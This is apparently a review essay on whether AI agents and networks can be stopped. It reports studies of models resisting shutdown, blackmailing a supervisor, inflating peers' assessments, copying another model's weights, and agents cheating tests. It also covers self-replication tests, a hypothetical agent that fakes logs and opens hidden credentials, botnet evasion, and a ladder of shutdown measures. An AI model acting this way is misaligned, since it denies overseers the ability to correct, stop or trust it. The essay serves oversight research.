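No shared goal is needed to explain this behavior. Each agent was trying to finish its own problem and responding to its instructions and the work it could see. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules, which would be surprising if they had adopted cheating as a shared goal. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted often cheated again later in the same conversation, but a new agent given only their notes was barely more likely to cheat than usual.

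The spread of cheating looks like one of Critch's agent-agnostic processes, since nobody directs it and any cheater can start it. But it depends on which model takes part. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

### A problem that belongs to nobody

Many agents in the July incident recognised that the attack was outside their task, but none tried to alert a human. The investigators found only three to six that considered it, and one of those decided that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found the same attitude in agents doing legitimate work.

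In one experiment, researchers asked either a single agent or a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it couldn't do both. In a test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 comes to $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between catching cases and saving money.

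Teams chose to save money more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models don't always do worse in teams. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

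Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they noticed. These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap, though the link was much weaker for the news recommender. The AI model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels. It did have to support every label with a quotation.

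The researchers gave the team a shared goal, but no member treated the goal as its own. An observer who modelled the team as a single agent would conclude that it cared less about patients than its members do when they work alone. Appointing one agent to take charge of safety, and having the manager write down what safety required, largely closed this gap, but having the agents review each other's work did not.

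### One agent for each user

In many real settings, nobody gives the agents a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with a team that had one agent per user. The 77 scenarios involved sharing a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for software changes. Each user wanted something different, and there wasn't enough for everyone.

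Separate agents usually did worse than a single agent. When researchers shared a computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could exchange messages and 7% if they couldn't. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever took any action fell from 66% to 10%. When making group orders and bookings, agents often completed the purchase before reading a message about what another user wanted.

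The gap exists only partly because a single agent knows everything from the start. At least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams at the clinic failed to book an urgent patient whose details had arrived in several calls. Instructing every agent to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what it heard raised the teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

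These bad joint outcomes arose without a shared goal. Paliskara and colleagues contrast them with the Hugging Face incident, where they say the agents shared the goal of solving a security task. That slightly overstates it, since each agent had its own task to pass. The agents had similar goals, like students in an exam, and cooperated because they thought the same trick would work for all of them. Users competing for one computing budget have no such reason to help each other.

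In this competition, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a better group result isn't evidence that the agents were cooperating. With four or eight users, Claude teams did better than the single agent when they had a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to get the most value out of the budget. The lead gave the team the common goal it had lacked, but when agents working for strangers share a resource, there may be nobody to appoint a lead.

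## Whether AI models resist shutdown of themselves or of others

None of these team experiments included an order to stop. Most experiments with such an order test a single model, and the best known comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues there gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it received a message that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

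Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. He doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. The resistance that remained after the researchers told the models to allow a shutdown is harder to dismiss. That instruction cut resistance to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. When the researchers added that it should shut down even if this interfered with its task, the rate fell only to 67%. It fell to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

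### Unclear instructions or a wish to survive

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, gives a simpler explanation than a drive to survive, which is that the user had asked for two incompatible things without making clear which took priority. The researchers built a test similar to Palisade's and ran it mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version. They applied a stricter standard than Palisade, counting anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, even an attempt to hand in the answers early.

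| Instruction to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no mention of allowing shutdown) | 7% |
| If a shutdown message comes, comply with it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown comes before every other instruction, and here is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down after handing in the answers | 100% |

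With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini didn't try to avoid shutdown in 500 runs either.

The last row is the most informative because the resistance disappears once the model has submitted its answers, when a shutdown can no longer interfere with the task. Gemini's written reasoning also fits this explanation. Whenever it failed to comply after a warning, it was looking for a way to finish the maths or save its progress.

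A model that never fails in 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a model told to stop a million times a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. The Google DeepMind researchers don't claim their wording would work everywhere, and they think resistance could return in a modified version of the test.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive, and agreed that something like a drive to complete the task explained much of it. But an instruction giving shutdown precedence over everything else hadn't eliminated resistance in every model. They also pointed out that somebody who searches long enough can find a prompt that produces or removes almost any behaviour. It therefore matters how hard the researchers searched, and Palisade found resistance in roughly the second set-up it tried.

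This seems a fair reply. Better wording helps when an operator knows in advance that shutdown might conflict with the task, but less so when the operator first thinks about shutdown after the agent has been working for six hours.

In the comments on the Google DeepMind post, a reader objected that the researchers' explanation didn't rule out instrumental convergence, since a model follows that logic if it works out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing a task and acts on that. The reader added that an explicit instruction may outweigh this logic, but users can't write one for every harmful step that might help with a task. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow kind of convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, from a general kind, in which training has made the model preserve itself whenever it can. The experiment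 is consistent with the narrow kind alone.

They mostly agree about what the models did. The reader expects the narrow kind to spread as models learn to carry out longer tasks, and an experiment with short maths problems can't settle whether it will. The difference matters for the off-switch objection, though, because a model of the narrow kind may obstruct a shutdown in the middle of a job but has no reason to spend months between jobs preparing for one.

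Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer a risk of catastrophe from Palisade's results. The task involved no significant harm. The results come from a single study of a single task. Most of the shutdown resistance came from Grok 4, one of thirteen models, which already had a reputation for being unusually unsafe. And Google DeepMind's results show that clearer instructions can remove the behaviour.

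Taken together, the last two reasons are weaker than they look, because Google DeepMind's researchers didn't test Grok 4, the model that had responded worst to instructions. Grok 4 also stands out only after the extra instructions. The single-study objection was reasonable when there was only one test, but other groups have since run quite different ones. The first reason is the strongest, because a model that resists shutdown until it finishes its maths might still stop if people were getting hurt. Nobody can test this with real harm, and a simulation would have to convince the model that the harm was real.

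### Protecting another model

Companies increasingly have one AI agent supervise another, so a model may be able to prevent another model's shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter and colleagues, tested whether eight models would do so, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In some scenarios, the model had to assess another agent's work, which was so poor that an honest assessment would lead to that agent's shutdown. In others, it could edit the settings that controlled the shutdown, or it had to clear a server that held the other agent's weights. The model learned from company files or a stored memory how well the two had worked together, and nobody asked it to protect the other agent.

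The researchers looked for four kinds of misbehaviour:

- putting errors into an assessment so that the peer would pass
- disabling the shutdown process
- following the rules only when it expected monitoring
- copying the peer's weights to another server

All eight models protected peers in at least some of these ways. They protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative, but did so more often for cooperative ones. Rates reached 99%, though this maximum doesn't show what was typical. The Slop, a news site, reports that Gemini 3 Flash's rate ranged from 35% for an adversarial peer to nearly 100% for a trusted one.

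Some of the behaviour was open. The Slop describes a run in which Gemini 3 Pro found another model's weights on a server it was supposed to clear, moved them to safety, and told its operators that they would have to destroy the model themselves. This is disobedience, but the operators still know where the weights are and can delete them. An inflated assessment is worse in this respect because the operators may never learn that there was a decision to make. Fortune (2026) concludes that an AI manager may not assess other agents accurately if a bad review could get them shut down.

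Peer protection matters for the plan to have AI systems monitor one another. In the example with five monitors, each missed faults by mistake. A monitor that protects its peers can notice a fault and still not report it, and monitors from different companies might all do this.

The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the models might be imitating human loyalty from their training data, or have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". Only the last explanation would suggest that AI systems side with one another against people. Researchers who repeated part of the study replaced the peer AI with a human employee, so that a low score led to dismissal instead of shutdown. The four models they tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This points towards a general reluctance to cause someone's removal, which is still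 a problem for an operator who needs an honest assessment.

In the repeat, the smaller models within one Qwen family tended to show more peer-preservation than the larger ones. This also casts doubt on the conclusion that AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* draws from the original results, that peer-preservation is an inherent characteristic of highly capable models.

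Models in the original study also protected themselves more when a peer was present. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found the same effect in a separate experiment, in which four older models had to evaluate themselves when their own shutdown was at stake. GPT-4o protected itself in 1% of cases when no peer was mentioned and in 43% when one was. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 2% and 83%.

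It is unclear why a peer makes such a difference. If the models had a strong general wish to survive, it should have been visible without one. The extra context may have made the shutdown seem more unjust, or the exercise more like a story. A developer who tested these two models only without a peer would have concluded that they hardly ever protect themselves, and would have been badly wrong about how they behave with one.

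### Staged scenarios

Many of the most alarming results come from invented situations. Thorstad describes one in which Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A model trained on many stories may recognise this set-up and continue the plot. According to AnIntent, critics told the news outlet Axios that the peer-preservation scenarios were also staged, and Potter denied claiming that the models had genuine motives. The researcher Peter Wallich, whom The Slop quotes, also cautions against talk of solidarity.

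If a model is role-playing, its behaviour is poor evidence of its goals but better evidence of what it might do, because a model playing a threatened AI can do real damage if it has access to real servers. But to judge that risk, an operator would need to know how often ordinary work resembles the scenario that prompted the role-play.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) investigated this question by giving ten models mundane office-like jobs on a computer, such as submitting a training run before a deadline or finishing some analyses before the machine they were using went out of service. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, which in most versions broke the rules. Some shortcuts involved disabling shutdown controls, and others involved taking money or computing time from another team.

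The models took shortcuts that counted as misbehaviour in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these, misbehaving in roughly 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that a model could finish only by breaking the rules, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Emphasising that success was critical had no comparable effect.

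These numbers cover more than shutdown, so they can't be compared directly with Palisade's, but the pattern is similar. Models broke the rules mostly when they had no other way to finish the task, and dramatic framing had much less effect.

### Current models

Newer models have replaced all those tested in the Palisade and peer-preservation studies. As of late 2026, leading models nearly always stop when an operator they can identify tells them to, at least in coding work. They stop less reliably when they can't tell who is asking.

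The evidence comes from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Elliott Thornley, who proved the theorem about shutdown. *ShutdownMod* cuts off a record of an agent at work, inserts a request to stop, and checks what a model does next. The researchers used six kinds of request, from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the budget was nearly spent. They applied them to two sets of standard coding tasks and to recorded sessions with real developers. The model could ask for confirmation that the request came from its operator.

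Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the failure rate was 0.8% on the standard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on those in Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in the developer sessions. The researchers also ran a smaller test without the check, and another in which they hid fake stop orders in files that the agent read. In the last column of the table, a failure means that the agent stopped.

| Model | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench | Failed to stop, developer sessions | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench without the check | Fake orders obeyed, out of 32 |
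|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 shows why a single failure rate can mislead. When it had no way to verify stop requests, it ignored 23% of the genuine ones, but also 31 of the 32 fakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all requests, genuine or fake. An agent that anybody can stop with a line of text in a spreadsheet is easy to sabotage, so operators should want some refusals. Giving Fable 5 a way to verify requests removed most of the trade-off between obeying genuine requests and ignoring fake ones.

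Grok has changed the most. Grok 4 often resisted even after Palisade had told it not to, whereas Grok 4.6 almost always stopped when the request was verifiable. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results don't suggest that newer and more capable models inevitably resist more.

In the developer sessions, 61% of failures came after the model had checked the request and learned that it was genuine, so doubt about who was asking doesn't explain every failure. Some models tried to finish the task first. Kimi K3 responded to the budget warning with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In other cases the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, so some of the failures were mistakes.

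Most failures on the standard tasks were also milder than what Palisade observed. The model ignored what it was told and issued its next command. That doesn't prevent an operator from ending the process, and it isn't shutdown resistance in the strict sense, but it would still be a problem if the agent were deleting files at the time.

Developers publish their own safety findings in documents called system cards. In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low". It raised the rating because of uncertainty after its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, not because of a finding about shutdown. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that "low" is still right for Mythos 5.2, which was released in November.

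Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal signs linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The forum writer cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that in an earlier model, Mythos Preview, awareness rose sharply in scenarios about shutdown resistance, so it was most common where it could most distort the results.

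Suspecting a test can make a model either less or more likely to resist shutdown. People usually assume that it makes the model behave better, which would make the measured rates too low. But a model that thinks the challenge is to get round the shutdown will try to do so, which would make the rates too high. In a third of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't comply with Google DeepMind's original instructions, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Biyani and colleagues offer some reassurance, since the leading models still complied in developer sessions that outside judges found much harder to recognise as tests than the standard tasks.

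### From one model to a network

Even low failure rates can matter in a large group. Suppose an operator tells a hundred agents to stop and each has an independent 1% chance of carrying on. The chance that at least one carries on is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the agents' failures always coincided, it would be 1%. Biyani and colleagues found that failures depended on the task, the wording of the request and how far the work had got, so a hundred copies of one model doing different jobs wouldn't all fail together.

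A single agent left running after a shutdown order is usually harmless, because the operator can repeat the order or end the process. It becomes a serious problem if it can start new agents, like the staffing agent in the earlier example. The failure rate therefore matters most among agents with permission to launch others, and a developer can limit that permission to very few agents.

Peer-preservation adds another way for a group of agents to keep running. A shutdown order that passes through an AI supervisor might fail even if the target agent would have obeyed it. The operator can avoid this by sending the order directly to the agents, provided somebody knows where they all are.

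In the peer-preservation scenarios, one model makes a single decision about whether to protect another, which does nothing to protect either of them. This does not show that a network of models would protect itself. To do that, its members would need to notice an attempt to stop any of them and respond when the operator changed methods.

Protecting individual members is also different from protecting the group. Models in the study often protected peers that were uncooperative or bad at their jobs, even though a group would benefit from losing such members. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents instead risked their own runs to help the rest. A group might survive longer because its members are willing to sacrifice themselves, so a model with no tendency to protect its peers could still belong to a group that is hard to stop.

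Researchers don't seem to have directly tested whether groups of AI agents resist shutdown by ordering a whole working group to stop. In such a test, twenty agents could share a project, a message board and the ability to start new agents. The researchers would first measure how often each agent fails to stop when it works alone. If the rate is 2%, they should expect an average of 0.4 agents to still be running after all twenty are ordered to stop. If five are still running an hour later, while twenty agents that can't communicate stop at the expected rate, then something about the group kept agents running.

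The researchers could then send the order to only one member and see whether it passes the order on, withholds it or warns the others. The agents would need a way to verify the order, or nobody could tell whether an agent was protecting the group or reasonably doubting that the order was real. A group that readily passes on stop orders would be easier for its operator to switch off, but without verification a single forged order could stop the whole group.

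## Whether a system running in many places can be stopped

Even perfectly obedient agents can be hard to stop if the order doesn't reach all of them. The earlier calculation gave each of a hundred agents an independent 1% chance of carrying on after a stop order. The result is the same if the 1% is the chance that, say, an agent's server is missing from the operator's records, rather than the chance that the agent disobeys. The table gives the chance that at least one agent keeps running.

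| How reliably the operator stops each copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Copies that share a point of failure can be stopped together. Suppose all hundred copies run on one account with a cloud provider, and closing the account works 99% of the time. The chance that any copy survives is 1%, and it would still be 1% with a million copies. If the copies are spread over ten providers, and each closure has the same independent chance of working, the chance that any copy survives rises to about 10%. The operator therefore needs to know how many separate shutdowns must succeed, which may be far fewer than the number of copies.

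The operator can also try again. If each of a hundred copies has a 1% chance of surviving each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then on average one copy survives the first attempt, and the chance that any copy survives both is about 1%. But a copy that survived because nobody knew about it will probably survive the second attempt for the same reason.

### Bitcoin and botnets

Some computer networks have outlasted serious attempts to stop them, even though they have no wish to survive. The best known is Bitcoin, in which people called miners run computers that compete to add the next batch of transactions to a shared record, and the winner receives new bitcoins. In May 2021, when nearly half of the network's computing power was in China, the Chinese government announced a crackdown on mining, and provinces closed mines over the following weeks. The network's total computing power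 had fallen by about half by early July, but it was back at its earlier peak by around the end of the year.

The recovery came from a rule in the software and from the profit available to miners. About every two weeks, the software adjusts the difficulty of the miners' puzzle so that a new batch appears every ten minutes on average. After half of the machines disappeared, the software made the puzzle easier, including by 28% in a single step on July 3. The reward for each batch stayed the same, so once the adjustment was complete, each remaining machine earned about twice as many bitcoins as before, which gave everyone outside China a reason to add machines.

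Many Chinese Bitcoin miners shipped their equipment abroad, to places such as Kazakhstan and Texas, and some carried on in secret. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of mining was zero in July 2021 and about a fifth by September.

This shows what happens when one country bans something that is profitable elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of what a ban by all the main mining countries would do, because nobody has tried one. Mines are also hard to hide from their electricity suppliers. When Kazakhstan ran short of power in January 2022, its grid operator cut the miners off.

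Botnets are networks of computers that criminals have infected and control from a distance. One of them, Conficker, began spreading through Windows machines in late 2008 and infected millions of them. To get instructions, each machine contacted internet addresses from a new list that the program generated every day. A later version generated 50,000 addresses a day, and each machine tried 500 of them. The criminals could reach about 1% of the machines that day by registering a single address, so the defenders had to block all 50,000. A coalition of security companies, researchers and the organisations that administer internet addresses tried to block them all, and the criminals eventually abandoned the botnet.

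In 2015, six years after the defenders had taken over the addresses Conficker used to get instructions, Hadi Asghari and colleagues found that nearly a million machines were still infected. National clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference. The machines kept checking for instructions, but nobody was sending any, so Conficker was still running in many places but did very little. Making a network harmless can be quite a different task from shutting it down completely.

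GameOver Zeus, which criminals used to steal banking passwords and spread ransomware, had no central server for the police to seize. Its roughly 500,000 to one million infected machines passed instructions and lists of addresses to one another. In June 2014, police from several countries and a group of security companies sent the machines false lists that redirected them to servers the authorities controlled. A court order also let them block the machines' backup addresses. The man the United States charged with running the botnet remained free, and criminals released a new version within weeks, but the original network did not recover.

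The GameOver Zeus botnet ran the same program on many machines, so they all had the same weakness. Shared flaws are bad in a group of monitors, but they help anyone trying to take a network down. Copies of one AI model may also share flaws, although a capable agent might change its methods after the first few copies were shut down.

Perez discusses court orders against two other botnets, Coreflood and Waledac, and points out that investigators first had to identify the infrastructure through which they could disrupt the botnets. A judge can't shorten that search by acting within hours.

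### What an AI agent needs to keep running

A leading AI model can't spread as cheaply as a botnet, because of the hardware it needs. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, but running the copy requires a server with about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips. If such a server rents for $20 an hour, the copy has to earn or steal about $14,400 a month, and both the payment company and the server's owner can cut it off.

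In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of RAND suggests that an AI system running without permission might have to gather computing power from scattered devices while contending with their defences. This would be much less of a problem for a small model. Colgan and colleagues note that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. They think cutting the power is unlikely to stop an agent that can set itself up elsewhere before people detect it and order the shutdown.

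Whether a few surviving copies matter depends on how quickly they can multiply and how quickly people can find them. Suppose a copy needs 20 days to earn enough to start another, and defenders find and stop each copy after 10 days on average. Each copy then produces half a successor on average, so a hundred survivors would lead to about a hundred more copies in total before the line died out. If defenders instead take 40 days to find each copy, it produces two successors on average, and a single survivor could have about a thousand descendants in the tenth generation. Defenders can stop the system without catching every copy at once, as long as they remove copies faster than it can replace them.

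The UK's AI Security Institute has tested some of the abilities that a model would need to replicate itself. Its RepliBench, published in April 2025, has 20 groups of tasks on obtaining weights, computing power and money, and on staying in place afterwards. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 when tested on only the hardest tasks in each group. Models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with providers' identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. In December 2025 the institute reported that the success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%.

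AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the failures in these tests are weak evidence that current models would fail. Colgan and colleagues report that agents under test have already acquired and used accounts and credentials that their operators didn't know about. The successes are also limited evidence, because testing steps separately doesn't show how long a copy would last once real providers were trying to remove it.

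### A ladder of six measures

Colgan and colleagues list the ways of stopping an AI system in a table, with each method for use when the ones above it have failed.

| Measure | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm using the system | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
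| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges | Many companies have to act, and one missed connection is enough |
| 6. Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system has computing power abroad |

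They illustrate the ladder with the licensed cyber agent that a mid-sized firm runs in somebody else's data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so no complete list of its access exists. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring shows nothing because the agent supplies it with false logs. This defeats the first two measures, and the third fails because the developer has no control over the firm's copy.

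The agent in this story is deliberately only moderately dangerous, because officials might ignore legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened but would have to respect them during a serious crime wave. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could lawfully cut the power fast enough. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the power grid don't provide for disconnecting an industrial facility quickly. The people who drafted them also didn't have in mind a building whose computers could harm people thousands of miles away.

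If the companies involved won't act, the realistic route is through the courts, but Heatmap says this could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. Even a lawful disconnection from the grid might achieve nothing, since data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on backup power.

A data-centre operator doesn't need an electricity regulator's permission to switch off its own servers. The gap in the law therefore matters only when the operator refuses, can't be reached or has lost control of the building's systems.

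If each of the six measures had an independent 50% chance of failing, all six would fail less than 2% of the time. But Colgan and colleagues argue that a system opposed to its operators would try to cause several failures together. Some failures would also coincide without any such effort. If nobody can find the hardware, nobody can shut down the facility, block its connections or cut its power.

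On this account, a system that merely persists is easier to stop. It wouldn't falsify its logs or open secret accounts to avoid a shutdown, so the first two measures would be much more likely to work. The ladder is least reliable against the kind of agent the first view describes.

### Who may order a stop

Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. Perez finds that existing law mostly doesn't settle even who should decide. Of 40 laws, standards and company frameworks for AI, only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those concern an AI system that is already running.

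The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but no public authority has the power to use it. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is scattered across the government and no institution exists to use it. Vietnam divides the job more clearly between companies and the state. After a serious incident, companies must take technical measures to fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can order a suspension. In the United States, no law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

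Perez also looked at what has stopped harmful AI systems in practice. Two AI models from rival companies classified incidents from a public database, and Perez decided the hardest cases. Excluding incidents in which AI played only an incidental part left 1,213.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A decision by the company or organisation responsible | 76 |
| A government order | 58 |
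| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff | 32 |

The database collects things that went wrong, so it is less likely to include a system that somebody quietly stopped in time. The 80% that nothing stopped is therefore not the failure rate for attempts to stop AI. The lower rows are more informative. They show that technical devices, which are what people usually imagine a kill switch to be, account for only 32 of the 241 stops.

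Perez judged that 632 of the incidents that nothing stopped could have been stopped if somebody had supplied what was missing, which was legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. Among systems that acted with little human supervision, technology was missing in 30 cases and legal authority in 5. Only six of those 30 cases involved software agents. Most of the others involved vehicles and robots, whose failures, such as a car not noticing a lorry, differ from the problem of an agent with a secret account. The figures are therefore weak evidence that new laws would do little about AI agents.

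Perez classed the system as resisting in only two of the 1,213 incidents, and neither system was much like an agent working to stay in operation. One was a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer. The other was the chatbot Grok, which kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it.

Resistance looks less formidable given Perez's argument that a model can act only through an ordinary program. If the model writes a command to copy itself, somebody can still cancel the program's password or cut its connection, whatever the model writes next. This works only if the person trying to stop the system controls the program, which they would not on a stolen server.

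Copies also weaken legal orders to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. Outsiders can't easily confirm that a company has deleted a model, so the order relied on a sworn statement from Everalbum. An order like this binds the company it names but doesn't remove copies that anyone else may have.

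The law can sometimes stop the use of something that is spread across many places. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model on March 11, European regulators on March 12 and the United States on March 13. They acted on preliminary evidence, before the cause was established. The aircraft were scattered around the world, but each was registered to a known owner and could not fly legally without a regulator's approval. No comparable register exists for running copies of an AI model.

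Perez proposes something closer to the aviation system. Companies would have a duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI agent at every site where a stop is possible. The government would have an emergency power over computing infrastructure, and regulators would have a right to the evidence they need to use that power. The power would address the gap that Colgan and colleagues found, though it would apply only to sites the government could locate.

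Perez would also require plans for what happens after a stop. In 2013 a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic when its locomotive caught fire. The firefighters who put out the fire shut down the engine, as railway instructions directed, but the engine had been supplying air to the brakes. About an hour before the train derailed, it was still standing on the slope, but its brakes were slowly losing pressure. It then rolled downhill and derailed in the town centre, killing 47 people. Similarly, an AI agent that has stopped can leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions that other systems will still carry out.

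### Options with worldwide reach

If a dangerous system had already spread around the world, the measures on the ladder might all be too local. Vermeer considers three drastic options for stopping an AI that threatens human survival or the continuity of government. The United States might be able to carry out all three alone and at short notice.

The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. At its strongest, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to ruin many small devices. But a windowless building with metal walls would cut that to about 50 volts, and large data centres may be well shielded in this way. The pulse might do more damage to the power grid.

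Each nuclear explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them, and other nuclear powers could not tell them from the start of a nuclear war. People would also lose computers and communications they needed to fight the AI, and the AI might recover from backups. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option, and it is hard to imagine a case in which it would be.

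Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but a complete shutdown might be impossible. One method is to attack the system that translates names, such as website addresses, into the numbers that computers use. The system depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States. If all 13 servers went down, stored copies of their records would keep many lookups working for about a day. An AI might not need names, because it could use the numbers directly.

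Another method is to stop large network companies from announcing routes for data, but many of these companies are outside the United States. A third is to disconnect cables and the exchange points where networks meet. There are more than 1,500 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, although satellites and private connections would remain.

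Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the system. Every copy would keep running wherever it was, and people would have to find and remove the copies without using the internet to coordinate.

The last option is to fight the AI with other AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread to the same machines and use up their computing power, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would look for copies and delete them. The defenders would have an advantage because their AI could use whole data centres, while its opponent would have to find computing power wherever it could. But a tightly controlled AI may be too constrained to win, and if people gave it more freedom, they might then have to stop it too. Vermeer thinks this option is highly speculative, but more likely to work than the other two.

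Since none of the three options looks reliable, Vermeer puts more weight on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis. The older cases support planning with other countries. When China acted alone against Bitcoin mining, much of it moved abroad, whereas coalitions that included private companies cut off the people controlling Conficker and GameOver Zeus. With agreements in place, countries could together shut down particular data centres, which would do far less damage than any option one country could impose on the world.

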